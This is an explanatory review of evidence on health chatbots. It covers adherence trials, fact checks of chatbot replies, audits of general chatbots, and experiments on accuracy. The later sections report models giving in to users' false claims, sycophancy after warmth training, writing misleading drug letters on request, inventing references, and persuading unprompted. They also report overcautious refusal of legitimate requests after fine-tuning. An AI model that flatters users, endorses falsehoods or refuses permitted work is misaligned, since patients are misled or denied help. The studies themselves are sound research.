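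A chatbot talking to smokers who don't want to quit has to change their minds, as the political chatbots did. It should therefore be more likely to overstate its case than one helping people who already want to quit, even though it has plenty of true arguments. None of these trials compared the accuracy of a chatbot that pressed people to quit with that of one that only answered their questions. Abroms and colleagues found nothing in BeFreeBot's replies that contradicted the US guidelines, but its users had already set a quit date.

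## Randomized trials of medication adherence chatbots

People have to keep taking a daily medicine for months or years, just as they have to keep off cigarettes. Up to half of patients don't take their heart and blood pressure medicines as prescribed, according to *The NUDGE trial pragmatic trial to enhance cardiovascular medication adherence* (Glasgow, Knoepke and colleagues, 2021). Trials of adherence chatbots report a sizable benefit on average, but that average comes mostly from small trials, at least one of which doesn't seem to have tested a chatbot. In by far the largest trial, a chatbot did no better than a plain text reminder.

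### How researchers measure adherence

The cheapest way to measure adherence is to ask patients how often they take their medicine, but some forget the doses they missed, and others hide them to please the person asking. Researchers can instead count the pills left in the bottle, though the count is the same whether a patient swallowed the missing pills or threw them away. A blood test can detect the drug itself, but for many drugs it reflects only the last few doses, so a patient who takes the medicine only just before each clinic visit can pass.

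These measures can disagree within a single trial. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Reduce the Risk of Nonadherence in Patients* (Labovitz and colleagues, 2017) tested an app with 28 stroke patients taking blood thinners. According to the review *Smartphone Apps for Managing Antithrombotic Therapy*, adherence by pill count was 97.2% with the app and 90.6% without it, but by blood level it was 100% and 50%. A few patients could account for much of the 50-point gap, but the pill counts may also have missed many untaken pills.

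Pharmacy records provide another measure, the proportion of days covered. Suppose a man picks up 30 statin tablets on day 1, another 30 on day 41 and another 30 on day 71. He has tablets for days 1 to 30 and days 41 to 90, which is 80 of the first 90 days, or 89%. Researchers often count anyone at 80% or above as adherent.

This measure doesn't depend on the man's memory or honesty, but it shows only that he had the tablets. If he picked up every refill on time but took none of the tablets, he would still score 100%. The records can also miss tablets he took, for example if he bought them at another pharmacy with a discount card.

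### Why the pooled average misleads

In their July 2026 meta-analysis, Chen and colleagues pooled six randomized trials with 5,636 participants. The standardized effect on adherence was 0.69, with an interval from 0.17 to 1.22. Real differences between trials, rather than chance, accounted for 97% of the variation in results, a measure called heterogeneity. The effects differed so much that the average doesn't describe any of the trials well.

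One trial, described below, supplied 4,640 of the participants (82%) and had an effect of 0.05, close to zero. Leaving it out raises the average effect only from 0.69 to 0.83, a surprisingly small change given its share of the participants.

The reason is the random-effects method, which weights each trial like this:

weight = 1 ÷ (*v* + *τ*²)

Here *v* is the uncertainty in one trial's result, which shrinks as the trial gets bigger, and *τ*² is the variance of the true effects across trials, which is the same for every trial. When *τ*² is much larger than *v*, the trials get similar weights. The published intervals imply that *τ*² was about 0.39, while *v* was about 0.001 for the largest trial and 0.18 for the smallest, so their weights were about 2.6 and 1.8. The largest trial had 166 times as many participants as the smallest but only about one and a half times the weight. If *τ*² were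 zero, the same six results would average about 0.2.

Random-effects weighting is a sensible way to estimate the average effect of similar programs, but it is less useful to a clinic that wants to know what its own chatbot will do. Effects vary so much between programs that a new one could plausibly have any effect from serious harm to a very large benefit.

Pill counts gave an effect of 1.05, much closer to the 1.14 for self-reports than to the 0.13 for refill records. However, 439 of the 467 patients in the pill-count trials came from a Pakistani trial in which patients told interviewers how many pills they had taken, so most of this evidence is also self-reported and doesn't independently support the self-report result.

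### The chatbot against a plain reminder

The largest trial is also the most informative, because it compared a chatbot with simpler messages. *Personalized Patient Data and Behavioral Nudges to Improve Adherence* (Ho, Glorioso and colleagues, 2025) enrolled 9,501 patients at three Colorado health systems. All had a condition such as high blood pressure or diabetes and were at least seven days late refilling a medicine for it. The meta-analysis used only two of the trial's four groups, the chatbot group and the usual care group.

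One group got plain text reminders that a refill was due. A second got "nudges", messages that used techniques from behavioral science. One, quoted in PCMED Project's *RCT Results*, asked patients to reply 1 if they would refill within two days or 2 if they were still working on a plan. The third group got nudges and, if they still hadn't refilled after several days, a chatbot. The fourth got no messages from the trial. Patients received messages only while a refill was late.

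The program followed a script, although Glasgow and colleagues call it an "AI chat bot". It asked patients what kept them from taking their medication and offered common solutions. Patients who had trouble remembering their pills, for example, could choose to keep a medication diary, involve a caretaker or set a phone alarm. The chatbot checked in a week later.

| Group | Days covered over 3 months | Days covered over 12 months | Adjusted gain over usual care at 12 months | Median length of first gap |
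|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reminder | 61.4% | 62.0% | 2.2 points | 9 days |
| Nudge | 61.1% | 62.3% | 2.0 points | 9 days |
| Nudge and chatbot | 61.6% | 63.0% | 2.3 points | 10 days |
| Usual care | 56.2% | 60.6% | | 15 days |

After a year, the chatbot group's gain over usual care was 2.3 points (interval 0.4 to 4.2), or about eight more days of medicine per year. Because the researchers were making three comparisons with usual care, they required a *p*-value below 0.017 instead of the usual 0.05, and the chatbot's result missed that threshold at 0.02. A small benefit may well be real, but the chatbot's adjusted gain was only 0.1 points larger than the plain reminder's, and the groups didn't differ in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths.

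All three kinds of message worked better at first, raising days covered by about five points over three months, though the researchers hadn't planned this analysis. Most refills last 30 or 90 days, so a text that brings one late refill forward has a much larger effect on the first few months than on the whole year.

The chatbot also had limited chances to help. At least a quarter of the patients in its group refilled within about a day of joining, before it could start. In *Engagement With Text Messaging Improves Cardiovascular Medication Adherence* (Shore-Plavec, Zucker and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of the same trial, only 47% of the patients who were sent messages replied to at least one. Those who replied had medicine for 71% of days, compared with 55.9% for those who didn't.

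People who answer texts probably also tend to refill their prescriptions, so these results don't show that a more engaging chatbot would raise adherence. Even patients who replied "STOP" to opt out had medicine for 67.5% of days, and opting out of reminders is unlikely to make anyone take more pills.

Other large trials of messages without a chatbot have had similar results. Drug Topics reported that in a 2026 trial with 20,604 adults who often missed their statins, 14.4% refilled within 14 days of a digital message, compared with 12% of those who got the usual communication, or about one extra refill for every 42 people. *Learnings from Implementation Strategies to Improve Lipid Management* describes an Australian trial in which personalized texts had no effect on adherence a year after patients were treated for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart.

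### Two trials with larger effects

*Effectiveness of a Multifaceted Mobile Health Intervention (Multi-Aid-Package) in Medication Adherence* (Arshed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2024) reports far better results with 439 patients at a hospital in Lahore, Pakistan, who had high blood pressure and did not take their medicine as prescribed. For six months, half of them got daily and weekly WhatsApp messages, including voice reminders and animated videos about the dangers of untreated high blood pressure. That half could also ask a doctor about doses and side effects at any hour.

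At the end of the trial, 37.7% of this group reported taking at least 80% of their pills, compared with 0.9% (2 of 219) of the group that got standard care. The standard-care figure is strangely low, because when researchers select people for poor adherence, some usually do better at the next check without any help. The trial's other adherence measure, a questionnaire, measured patients' confidence in taking their medicine correctly, not how often they took it.

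Blood pressure is harder to misreport. A nurse who didn't know which group patients were in found a median systolic pressure (the upper number) of 155 with the program and 162 without it, after both groups had started at 159, so the program probably helped. But Arshed and colleagues describe staff sending the messages and a doctor answering questions, with no chatbot involved, so the trial is better evidence about having a doctor on call than about chatbots.

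The other favorable result comes from *Behavioral Nudges as Patient Decision Support for Medication Adherence* (Horne, Muhlestein and colleagues, 2021), which followed 182 heart patients in Utah who needed statins. Software from a company called CareCentra used machine learning to tailor the content and timing of messages to each patient's motivations and abilities. According to pharmacy claims, patients who received the messages had statins for 74.2% of days over a year, compared with 63.9% for the others.

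A gain of ten points would matter to patients, but the rough interval runs from less than 1 point to 20, so the true effect could be as small as the one in Colorado. Deaths, heart attacks and other serious events didn't clearly differ between the groups. CareCentra also made in-kind contributions to the study, and three of the researchers had invented tools that it licensed, although they report that the funders had no role in the analysis. If the larger effect is real, more frequent messages may explain it. Ho and colleagues point out that the Utah messages generally came every week, while theirs came only after a patient was late.

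### Reminding and persuading

People miss doses for different reasons. One man forgets his statin when he travels. Another has read that statins damage muscles and has decided to stop. A text that says "time for your pill" may be all the first man needs, and it makes no claim about the drug that could be wrong. It does nothing for the second man, who already knows that he isn't taking it. A chatbot that wants to change his mind has to discuss benefits and risks, including side effects that some patients feel only because they expect them. (Some patients can't afford the drug, which neither approach solves.)

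Most of the six pooled trials combined reminders with some kind of education or coaching.

| Trial | Help with forgetting | Help with doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Texts after a late refill, suggestions such as a phone alarm | Scripted questions about obstacles, including the treatment itself |
| Labovitz and colleagues | Reminders, and a phone camera that checked whether the patient took the pill | None described |
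| Horne and colleagues | Nudges timed for each patient | Nudges matched to each patient's motivations |
| Prakash and colleagues | Reminders in an app for chemotherapy patients in India | Education and coaching in the app |
| Arshed and colleagues | Daily reminders | Videos and a doctor on call |
| Caballero Mateos and colleagues | Weekly contact | Lessons and a diabetes coach |

The coach in the last trial was probably a person too. *Efficacy of a Digital Educational Intervention for Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Caballero Mateos, Morales Portillo and colleagues, 2025) describes an "online expert" whom patients could reach by phone, WhatsApp or Skype.

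Chen and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that chatbots work better when they combine reminders, education and live answers. The effect was 0.76 for programs with all three functions and 0.77 for those with reminders and education only. Only the first estimate was statistically significant, but the two are practically the same size. Comparing the groups also can't show whether education helps, because the trials differed in other ways. The only trial classed as reminders alone, the Colorado one, was also the largest and used refill records. Both trials with all three functions relied on patients' reports and had people answering patients' questions.

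None of the descriptions of these six trials mentions an LLM, and Chen and colleagues suggest adding one as a future step. Some chatbots outside the six come closer to arguing for a medicine. *MARIA (Medical Assistance and Rehabilitation Intelligent Agent) for Medication Adherence* (Abdullah, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule-based chatbot designed to encourage heart failure patients to take their pills. The researchers drew on a form of therapy that builds confidence, partly through stories of other patients' success. They also reviewed sales-like techniques, such as asking several questions that are easy to say yes to before making the real request. Their study was a design exercise in which people played the part of the chatbot for 20 patients, so it can't show whether the approach raises adherence.

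A chatbot for patients taking the cancer drug capecitabine answered questions, and more than 90% of its recommendations were accurate. But all 40 patients in the study used it, so there was no comparison group. The review *Digital interventions in medication adherence* also describes a trial in which insulin adherence was 32.7% higher among diabetes patients who used a voice-based conversational AI.

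More trials are appearing, but they are hard to classify by what the program tells patients. Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, found 22 randomized trials of conversational or adaptive AI in a search that ran to January 2026. They judged these trials' results more consistently positive than those of other medical AI, including for adherence. But the category combines coaching, monitoring and education, so the results don't show how well an LLM would improve adherence by arguing for taking a medicine, or how accurate its arguments would be.

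A deployer can avoid that risk by sending plain reminders to patients who merely forget, since these worked as well as the chatbot in Colorado. Patients with doubts are harder to help. In an editorial on the 2026 statin trial, quoted by epocrates, the cardiologist Luke Laffin doubts that any calls or messages can produce lasting gains among the many high-risk patients who still don't take their medicine. The editorial suggests long-acting drugs such as inclisiran, a cholesterol injection given twice a year. That would solve the problem for the man who forgets his statin when he travels, but someone who distrusts statins would still have to be convinced that the injection is safe.

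## Fact checks of what health chatbots tell people

Few of the vaccination, smoking and medication studies checked whether the chatbot's statements were true. The researchers who did check LLM chatbots found almost no errors, but they read few conversations and mostly didn't look for missing information. Audits of general chatbots such as ChatGPT have reported much higher error rates, partly because the researchers asked harder questions.

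### Checks inside the behavior change studies

The Penn team told its chatbots to persuade parents to accept the HPV vaccine, so any errors could have come from trying to persuade. In an early report on the trial, *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) say that a licensed clinician reviewed 50 of the chatbots' replies and judged them all accurate and clinically appropriate.

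Some of the replies that the clinician didn't see may still have contained errors. If a share *p* of all such replies were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 50 random ones would be:

(1 − *p*)⁵⁰

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.058, so the result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. Dividing 3 by the number of replies checked gives approximately the same limit. To bring the limit down to 1%, the clinician would have had to read about 300 replies without finding an error.

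The researchers also chose the 50 replies only from those that GPT-4o-mini had labeled "high" in evidence, so they weren't a random sample of everything the chatbots wrote. These replies probably contained the most checkable claims, so they were a good place to look for factual errors. But a reply such as "You have nothing to worry about" contains little evidence and could still mislead a parent. The researchers also don't report checking for omissions, so a reply that left out fainting could have passed.

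In the political experiments, 38% of GPT-4o's claims failed the fact check when it was given the information prompt. If the HPV chatbots' claims had been wrong that often, the clinician should have found errors in many of the 50 replies, so an error rate that high is unlikely even though the sample is small. This fits the prediction that a chatbot can persuade people and stay mostly accurate when plenty of true evidence supports its advice.

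Abroms and colleagues checked all 328 replies from BeFreeBot, the chatbot that helps smokers quit. Two coders read the conversations, and a third settled disagreements. None of the replies contradicted the US guidelines on quitting. The same shortcut would put the upper limit on the error rate at about 1%, but the replies went to only 16 people, and four of them sent more than half of the texts. Errors may cluster in certain conversations, so counting conversations is safer. Finding no errors in 16 conversations is compatible with errors in up to 17% of conversations.

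The coders looked only for advice on quitting that fell outside the guidelines, so they might not have flagged a false statement about how long cravings last. Some coders had also helped develop the chatbot, which the researchers acknowledge could bias the results.

This review did count some omissions. BeFreeBot recommended considering medication to 14 of the 16 people. The other two never got that recommendation, although the chatbot's library listed approved products. It recommended professional counseling to 13 people and support from peers to 11, and gave 13 advice on handling cravings. Some conversations may have been too short to cover everything.

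#### Accurate messages for the wrong patient

The chatbot for patients taking capecitabine, a chemotherapy tablet, made far more errors. It used scripted surveys and software that interprets text messages. *Pilot Study of a Mobile Phone Chatbot for Medication Adherence* (Lau-Min, Marini and colleagues, 2024) found incorrect recommendations in 284 of 3,895 exchanges about medication (7.3%) and in 13 of 527 about symptoms (2.5%). Its accuracy of "more than 90%" therefore meant about seven incorrect recommendations per patient over three months, for a drug whose helpful and harmful doses are close together.

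Most of the errors concerned the individual patient's treatment or messages rather than medicine in general. An earlier report on the first 20 patients, *An augmented intelligence mobile phone chatbot for medication adherence and toxicity management* (2022), attributes 55% of the medication errors to a mismatch with the patient's chemotherapy schedule and 32% to a mismatch with the prescribed dose. Most of the symptom errors occurred because the software misinterpreted what the patient had written. A fact-checker who didn't know the patient's schedule would see nothing wrong with "Take your tablets tonight," but the advice would be harmful to a patient who is supposed to be taking a week off the drug.

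Before the trial reported in *Feasibility and Preliminary Effectiveness of the ChulaCancer Mobile Chatbot for Supportive Care*, cancer doctors and pharmacists validated the material for a Thai chatbot for chemotherapy patients. Their review is good evidence that the material was sound, but someone still has to read real conversations to find out whether each patient got the right message.

#### Studies without a published accuracy figure

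Hou and colleagues also relied on checks made before the trial. Besides the experts' review of the library, six health professionals and 20 parents tried the chatbot for two weeks. The team used their feedback to improve the chatbot's roles and interface and to add a list of common questions. Two experts sorted all 16,950 questions from parents by topic. However, the trial report gives no accuracy figure for the answers and leaves the chatbot's evaluation to a separate paper.

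Some indirect evidence suggests that the answers were sound. Parents in the chatbot group improved slightly at recognizing false rumors about HPV, from an average score of 2.5 out of 4 to 2.7, while the other group stayed at 2.4. That improvement would be surprising if the chatbot had often repeated the rumors.

The medication trials seem to have checked even less. Chen and colleagues list how seven studies monitored safety, and they list an audit of the chatbot's messages only for the capecitabine study, which had no comparison group. The other six studies were randomized trials. For five of them, the review lists measures such as laboratory tests, safety calls or access to a doctor, and for the sixth it lists nothing. Some of these teams may have checked messages without the review recording it.

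| Study | Who checked | What they checked | Errors found | Omissions counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | One clinician | 50 replies labeled high in evidence | None | Not reported |
| *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent* | Automated fact check | Individual claims | 0.4% of claims | No |
| Abroms and colleagues | Two coders and a tiebreaker | All 328 replies, to 16 people | None against the guidelines | Yes, for four kinds of advice |
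| Lau-Min and colleagues | Two clinicians | 4,422 text exchanges | 6.7% of exchanges | Not reported |
| Hou and colleagues | Experts, before the trial | The library, not the trial's answers | No figure reported | Not reported |

### Audits of general chatbots

Audits of general chatbots measure their accuracy when nobody has told them to promote a treatment. In February 2025, Tiller, Marcon and colleagues asked each of five chatbots 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance (*Generative artificial intelligence driven chatbots and medical misinformation*, 2026). Two experts rated 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026).

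An answer counted as problematic if following it without professional advice could plausibly lead someone without medical training to harm or to an ineffective treatment. The raters considered completeness as well as accuracy. According to BMJ Group's press release, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, they also looked for false balance, where an answer treats scientific and unscientific claims as equally credible. The answers sounded confident and included few caveats, and the chatbots refused to answer only two questions.

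The researchers deliberately chose questions that might push the models toward misinformation. Hedrih (2026) quotes some in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*, including "Does 5G cause cancer?" and "Which supplements are best for overall health?" The first has a short, well-known answer, but the second assumes that healthy people should take supplements, and a model that answers on that assumption will recommend several. Open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. BMJ Group notes that the difficult questions may have made problematic answers look more common than they are in everyday use.

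The audit scored whole answers, so its result doesn't mean that half of the chatbots' claims were wrong. If an answer contains ten claims and each independently has a 4% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%. The UK political experiments scored individual claims, so their error rates aren't comparable with the audit's share of problematic answers.

The choice of questions can greatly change a chatbot's accuracy score. In *Using ChatGPT to evaluate cancer myths and misconceptions*, experts rated ChatGPT's answers to 13 questions from a US National Cancer Institute web page and put its accuracy at 96.9%. The questions covered common myths, and the institute had already published the answers online, so ChatGPT may have learned them during training.

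In the audit by Tiller and colleagues, the chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition, athletic performance and stem cells. This roughly fits the idea that models are more accurate when they can draw on a large, consistent body of evidence. But the researchers wrote different questions for each topic, so some sets may have been harder.

#### Newer models

The audit appeared in April 2026 but tested models that were available by the end of 2024. Hedrih lists them as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5.

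*Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tests newer models on a much narrower subject, an injury to the cartilage and ligaments of the wrist. Eight of the 44 answers (18%) contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, but none was potentially harmful. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave four of the flawed answers, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave none. Each chatbot gave only 11 answers, so this is weak evidence that ChatGPT and Perplexity are better. Finding no errors in 11 answers is compatible with an error rate of up to about 24%.

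Newer models can still cite sources that don't exist. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* compares the models' answers to questions about rosacea, a skin condition that reddens the face. The share of invented references ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, so fewer of its answers could contain invented ones.

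By contrast, *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots’ Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* found no invented studies or links in four chatbots' answers about the HPV vaccine, although some links to CDC pages no longer worked. More has been written about the HPV vaccine than about rosacea, which may have helped. The chatbots may also have differed in whether they could search the web.

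In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, raters judged 17.3% of experts' answers about weight-loss surgery incorrect, compared with 5.4% of chatbots' answers. They counted an answer as incorrect if it lacked key information, so brief answers may have raised the experts' error rate. Still, a health department that rejects a chatbot because of its errors should also check how often its staff make errors.

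### What accurate answers leave out

Koh, Ngiam and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Counter Vaccine Hesitancy?*, asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) fifteen questions about vaccines in October 2023, and two doctors reviewed the answers. In one question, a 28-year-old man asked why he should get the HPV vaccine. ChatGPT correctly listed the cancers it helps prevent in men and suggested talking to a doctor. It didn't mention that US guidelines routinely recommend the vaccine for men only up to age 26 and leave the decision to the man and his doctor from 27 to 45.

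That omission made the case for vaccination look stronger than it was for this man, although nobody had told ChatGPT to promote vaccines. When other questions raised doubts about mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, ChatGPT corrected the myths but didn't mention that other types of vaccine existed. A parent who objected only to mRNA vaccines might have accepted one of those, so this omission could have worked against vaccination.

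The two doctors had no formal scoring system, so they couldn't say how often ChatGPT left something out. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* used a better method for questions about nerve pain caused by diabetes. Each of its 60 questions had six points, chosen from medical guidelines, that an answer should cover. Five reviewers scored 300 answers from five chatbots and deducted marks for each point an answer missed.

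Their agreement on these scores was 0.87, where 1 is perfect. In the quiz experiments by Jones and colleagues, agreement was only 0.36 among raters judging whether a statement was misleading. The two figures come from different statistics and tasks, but the gap suggests that omissions are easier to judge with a list of required points. For the HPV vaccine, such a list might include sore arms, fainting and the number of doses.

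### Two chatbots in public use

The World Health Organization (WHO) released S.A.R.A.H., a health assistant based on OpenAI's technology, in April 2024. It covers quitting smoking and other healthy habits. According to Abroms and colleagues, it is available in eight languages, and more than 40,000 people have used it.

Before testing BeFreeBot, the same team examined answers about quitting from several ChatGPT-based chatbots, including S.A.R.A.H. About 80% of the answers recommended professional counseling, but only 53% suggested considering nicotine replacement, such as patches or gum, and 14% other prescription drugs. The chatbots had the most trouble with questions about quitting cold turkey, using gummies or trying hypnosis. These percentages combine all the chatbots, so S.A.R.A.H. may have done better or worse. They describe single answers, so a smoker who kept asking might have heard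 about medication later.

Users' opinions can't replace fact checks. *Florence Chatbot Evaluations, WHO Dialogic Commitment, and Vaccination Intention* (Lan, Zhu and Cheng, 2026) analyzes 2023 survey responses from 416 Americans who had asked Florence, an earlier WHO assistant, three set questions about COVID-19 vaccines. Those who found Florence competent tended to see the WHO as more willing to listen, and people who saw the WHO that way were more likely to intend to get vaccinated. The researchers point out that perceived competence isn't the same as accuracy. Jones and colleagues found that people who get no feedback may keep trusting an LLM that is always wrong.

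The US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew its chatbot, Tessa, in 2023 after users reported that it had given them dieting advice. It had suggested that they count calories and weigh themselves regularly, which can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Tessa began as a rule-based chatbot, but the company that ran it had added generative AI, so checks of the original script couldn't cover everything it might write.

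Tessa also shows why accuracy depends on the user. Counting calories is ordinary advice for many people who want to lose weight, and a fact-checker who saw only the reply might have judged it accurate. Researchers would need a random sample of Tessa's conversations, not just the complaints, to estimate how often it gave such advice.

### Persuasion without an instruction to persuade

Models use persuasive techniques even when nobody asks them to, so the audits of general chatbots may not be a neutral baseline for judging chatbots that promote vaccines or medicines. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They took the opening questions from Reddit, on marketing, politics, mental health and general explanations, and had an LLM play the user. They told the model to be persuasive in some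 conversations and gave it only minimal instructions in others.

One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labeled the replies using a list of 40 persuasive techniques. When the models were not told to persuade, 7,654 of their 7,657 replies contained at least one technique, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular replies that people had written to the same Reddit posts. The models appealed to logic most often, in 68.9% of replies. They offered encouragement in 53.1% of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% across all topics.

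These figures probably exaggerate how much models try to persuade, because a reply that gives a reason for its advice can count as a logical appeal, and most people would want a health chatbot to give reasons. The researchers also caution that a message that uses a persuasive technique may not persuade anyone. They didn't measure whether people changed their minds or whether the replies were accurate.

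The instruction to persuade still changed the replies. Framing, or presenting information in a way that favors one conclusion, rose by 18.4 percentage points. Replies that encouraged the user to reflect fell by 17.6 points, to 3.7%. A health department that adds "get the child vaccinated" to its prompt might therefore get more one-sided replies and fewer questions about what the parent thinks, even if every claim remains true.

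### Why error rates can't isolate the effect of persuasion

A careful audit can estimate how often a particular chatbot makes errors on particular questions, but it can't show whether persuasion caused those errors. Taken at face value, the studies would even suggest that persuasion makes chatbots more accurate. Only 0.4% of claims failed the check for a chatbot told to promote the HPV vaccine, while Tiller and colleagues found about half of the answers problematic for chatbots without any such instruction.

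That comparison is meaningless because the studies differed in almost every other way too. One checked claims about a well-researched vaccine, and the other rated whole answers to questions chosen for their difficulty. They also used different models and different standards for what counted as an error. Even two audits of the same model can produce different results if one covers 5G and the other covers supplements.

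Comparing conversations within a single trial doesn't solve the problem either. For example, if the HPV chatbot made more errors with the parents it persuaded, it might be because those parents asked more questions.

Poungpeth and colleagues have already generated conversations from the same opening questions, with and without an instruction to persuade. Fact-checking the mental health conversations would be an easy first test of whether the instruction causes errors, although real patients might respond differently from an LLM playing a user.

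## Experiments on what makes health answers less accurate

No published experiment seems to have compared the accuracy of a health chatbot told to persuade people with that of the same model given a neutral instruction. The closest experiments instead changed how warm a model sounded, how readily it went along with false claims, or whether it looked up facts before arguing. Some of these changes made medical answers much less accurate.

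### Training models to sound warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style without changing its meaning or facts. They then trained five models to imitate the warm replies: GPT-4o, two Llama models from Meta, and one model each from Mistral and Alibaba.

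The researchers tested each model before and after this training on 500 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The warm models' error rate on the medical questions was 8.6 percentage points higher than the original models', the largest increase among the four sets of questions. The smallest increase was 4.9 points, for general knowledge.

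Warmth raised error rates more when users sounded upset or were mistaken. Across all four sets, it added 7.4 percentage points to the error rate on plain questions and 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness. When the user stated a wrong belief, it added 11 points. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. A patient may express both distress and a mistaken belief in one message, such as "I'm so tired of all this, and I think I can stop my blood thinner now."

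The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the researchers work, gives a medical example in a summary with the same title. Most models answer that coughing doesn't stop a heart attack, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

Training in any style can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten to be cold (direct, concise and unemotional). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but their error rates were still 7.0 points higher after adjusting for length. Apart from the smallest Llama model, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and math, so a deployer who ran only those tests would miss the problem.

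#### Whether warmth or retraining does the damage

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation. They trained three models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, once with the original replies and once with warm versions. The table shows the share of correct answers on MedQA and on Medical-o1, a test of medical reasoning.

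| Model and test | Before training | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 59% | 57% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Medical-o1 | 43% | 42% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 66% | 63% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B, Medical-o1 | 49% | 37% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1, MedQA | 68% | 58% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Medical-o1 | 47% | 37% | 37% |

Most of the loss in accuracy came from the training itself. Training on warm replies never lowered a score by more than 2 points compared with training on the original replies, and chance could easily produce a difference that small with 500 to 700 questions per test.

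Retraining alone can't explain the results of Ibrahim and colleagues, because their cold models stayed accurate after training on the same conversations. But they ran that control only on larger models, while Shi and colleagues included two small models and used about ten times as many conversations. So warmth may reduce medical accuracy in some models and not in others. A deployer who retrains a model to be friendlier should compare it with both the model before retraining and a version trained on the same conversations in their original style.

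#### Changing only the prompt

A health department is more likely to write a prompt than to train a model. Ibrahim and colleagues found that asking for warmth in a prompt had weaker and less consistent effects than training. But when Shi and colleagues used a prompt that asked for warmth in every reply, Llama-3.1-8B's score on medical reasoning halved, from 43.4% to 21.7%. The same prompt raised its math score from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because the detailed instructions helped it work through the problems. Testing a new prompt on one subject may therefore not show how it affects another.

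Prompts unrelated to tone can also change accuracy. *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge* reports tests of 13 models on 1,886 vaccine questions. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the odds of a correct answer by 21%. At that rate, a model that gets 86% right would drop to about 83%.

### Going along with false claims

In an experiment on false requests, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025, *When helpfulness backfires*) asked five models to write persuasive letters saying that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that people should take the generic version instead. The two are the same drug, just as Tylenol is acetaminophen, so the advice makes no sense. Earlier tests had shown that the models could match brand names to generic names almost perfectly.

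GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests, and the smaller of two Llama models complied with 47. The larger Llama model did best, but it refused only 21.

The models refused more often when they were given better instructions. When the researchers told them that they could refuse, GPT-4o turned down 31 of the 50 requests and GPT-4 turned down 32. When the researchers also told them to recall how the two drug names were related, each refused 47 requests and gave the right reason. The smaller Llama model also refused more often, but mostly without explaining why. The researchers note that such reminders are hard to use widely because someone has to know in advance which fact the model will need.

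After fine-tuning on 300 examples, the models needed no reminder to refuse. GPT-4o-mini refused all 100 false requests about cancer drugs that weren't in the examples, up from 12, and the smaller Llama model refused 99, up from 30. Their scores on general tests barely changed. But of 20 legitimate requests, some based on real drug recalls, GPT-4o-mini complied with only 15 and the Llama model with 12, although both explained their refusals.

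Chen, Gao and colleagues didn't ask for the same letters in a neutral style, so the experiment can't show whether asking for persuasion made the models more likely to mislead. Because every request was based on a falsehood, the results are more relevant to a chatbot that promotes a useless supplement than to one that promotes the HPV vaccine.

#### When the user pushes back

Patients can also introduce false claims. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 500 medical questions in 1.2 million trials. When a false claim appeared in the user's first message, the models endorsed it 2.5% of the time. When the user raised it after a correct answer, the models switched to the false claim 7.0% of the time. This rate ranged from 0.4% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 14.1% for a version of DeepSeek-R1.

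Putting the verified answer in the prompt, much as retrieval would, reduced the rate from 3.7% to 1.3% when the claim came first, but only from 7.8% to 6.3% when it came as a challenge. Retrieving from a vetted library may therefore protect a chatbot's first answer better than its reply to "Are you sure?"

Some models give in much more often in harder tests. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), 19 models played doctors in simulated emergency visits and gave in to about 36% of patients who appealed to fear. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), models changed about 30% of their correct decisions to a wrong answer when a made-up clinician's opinion supported it.

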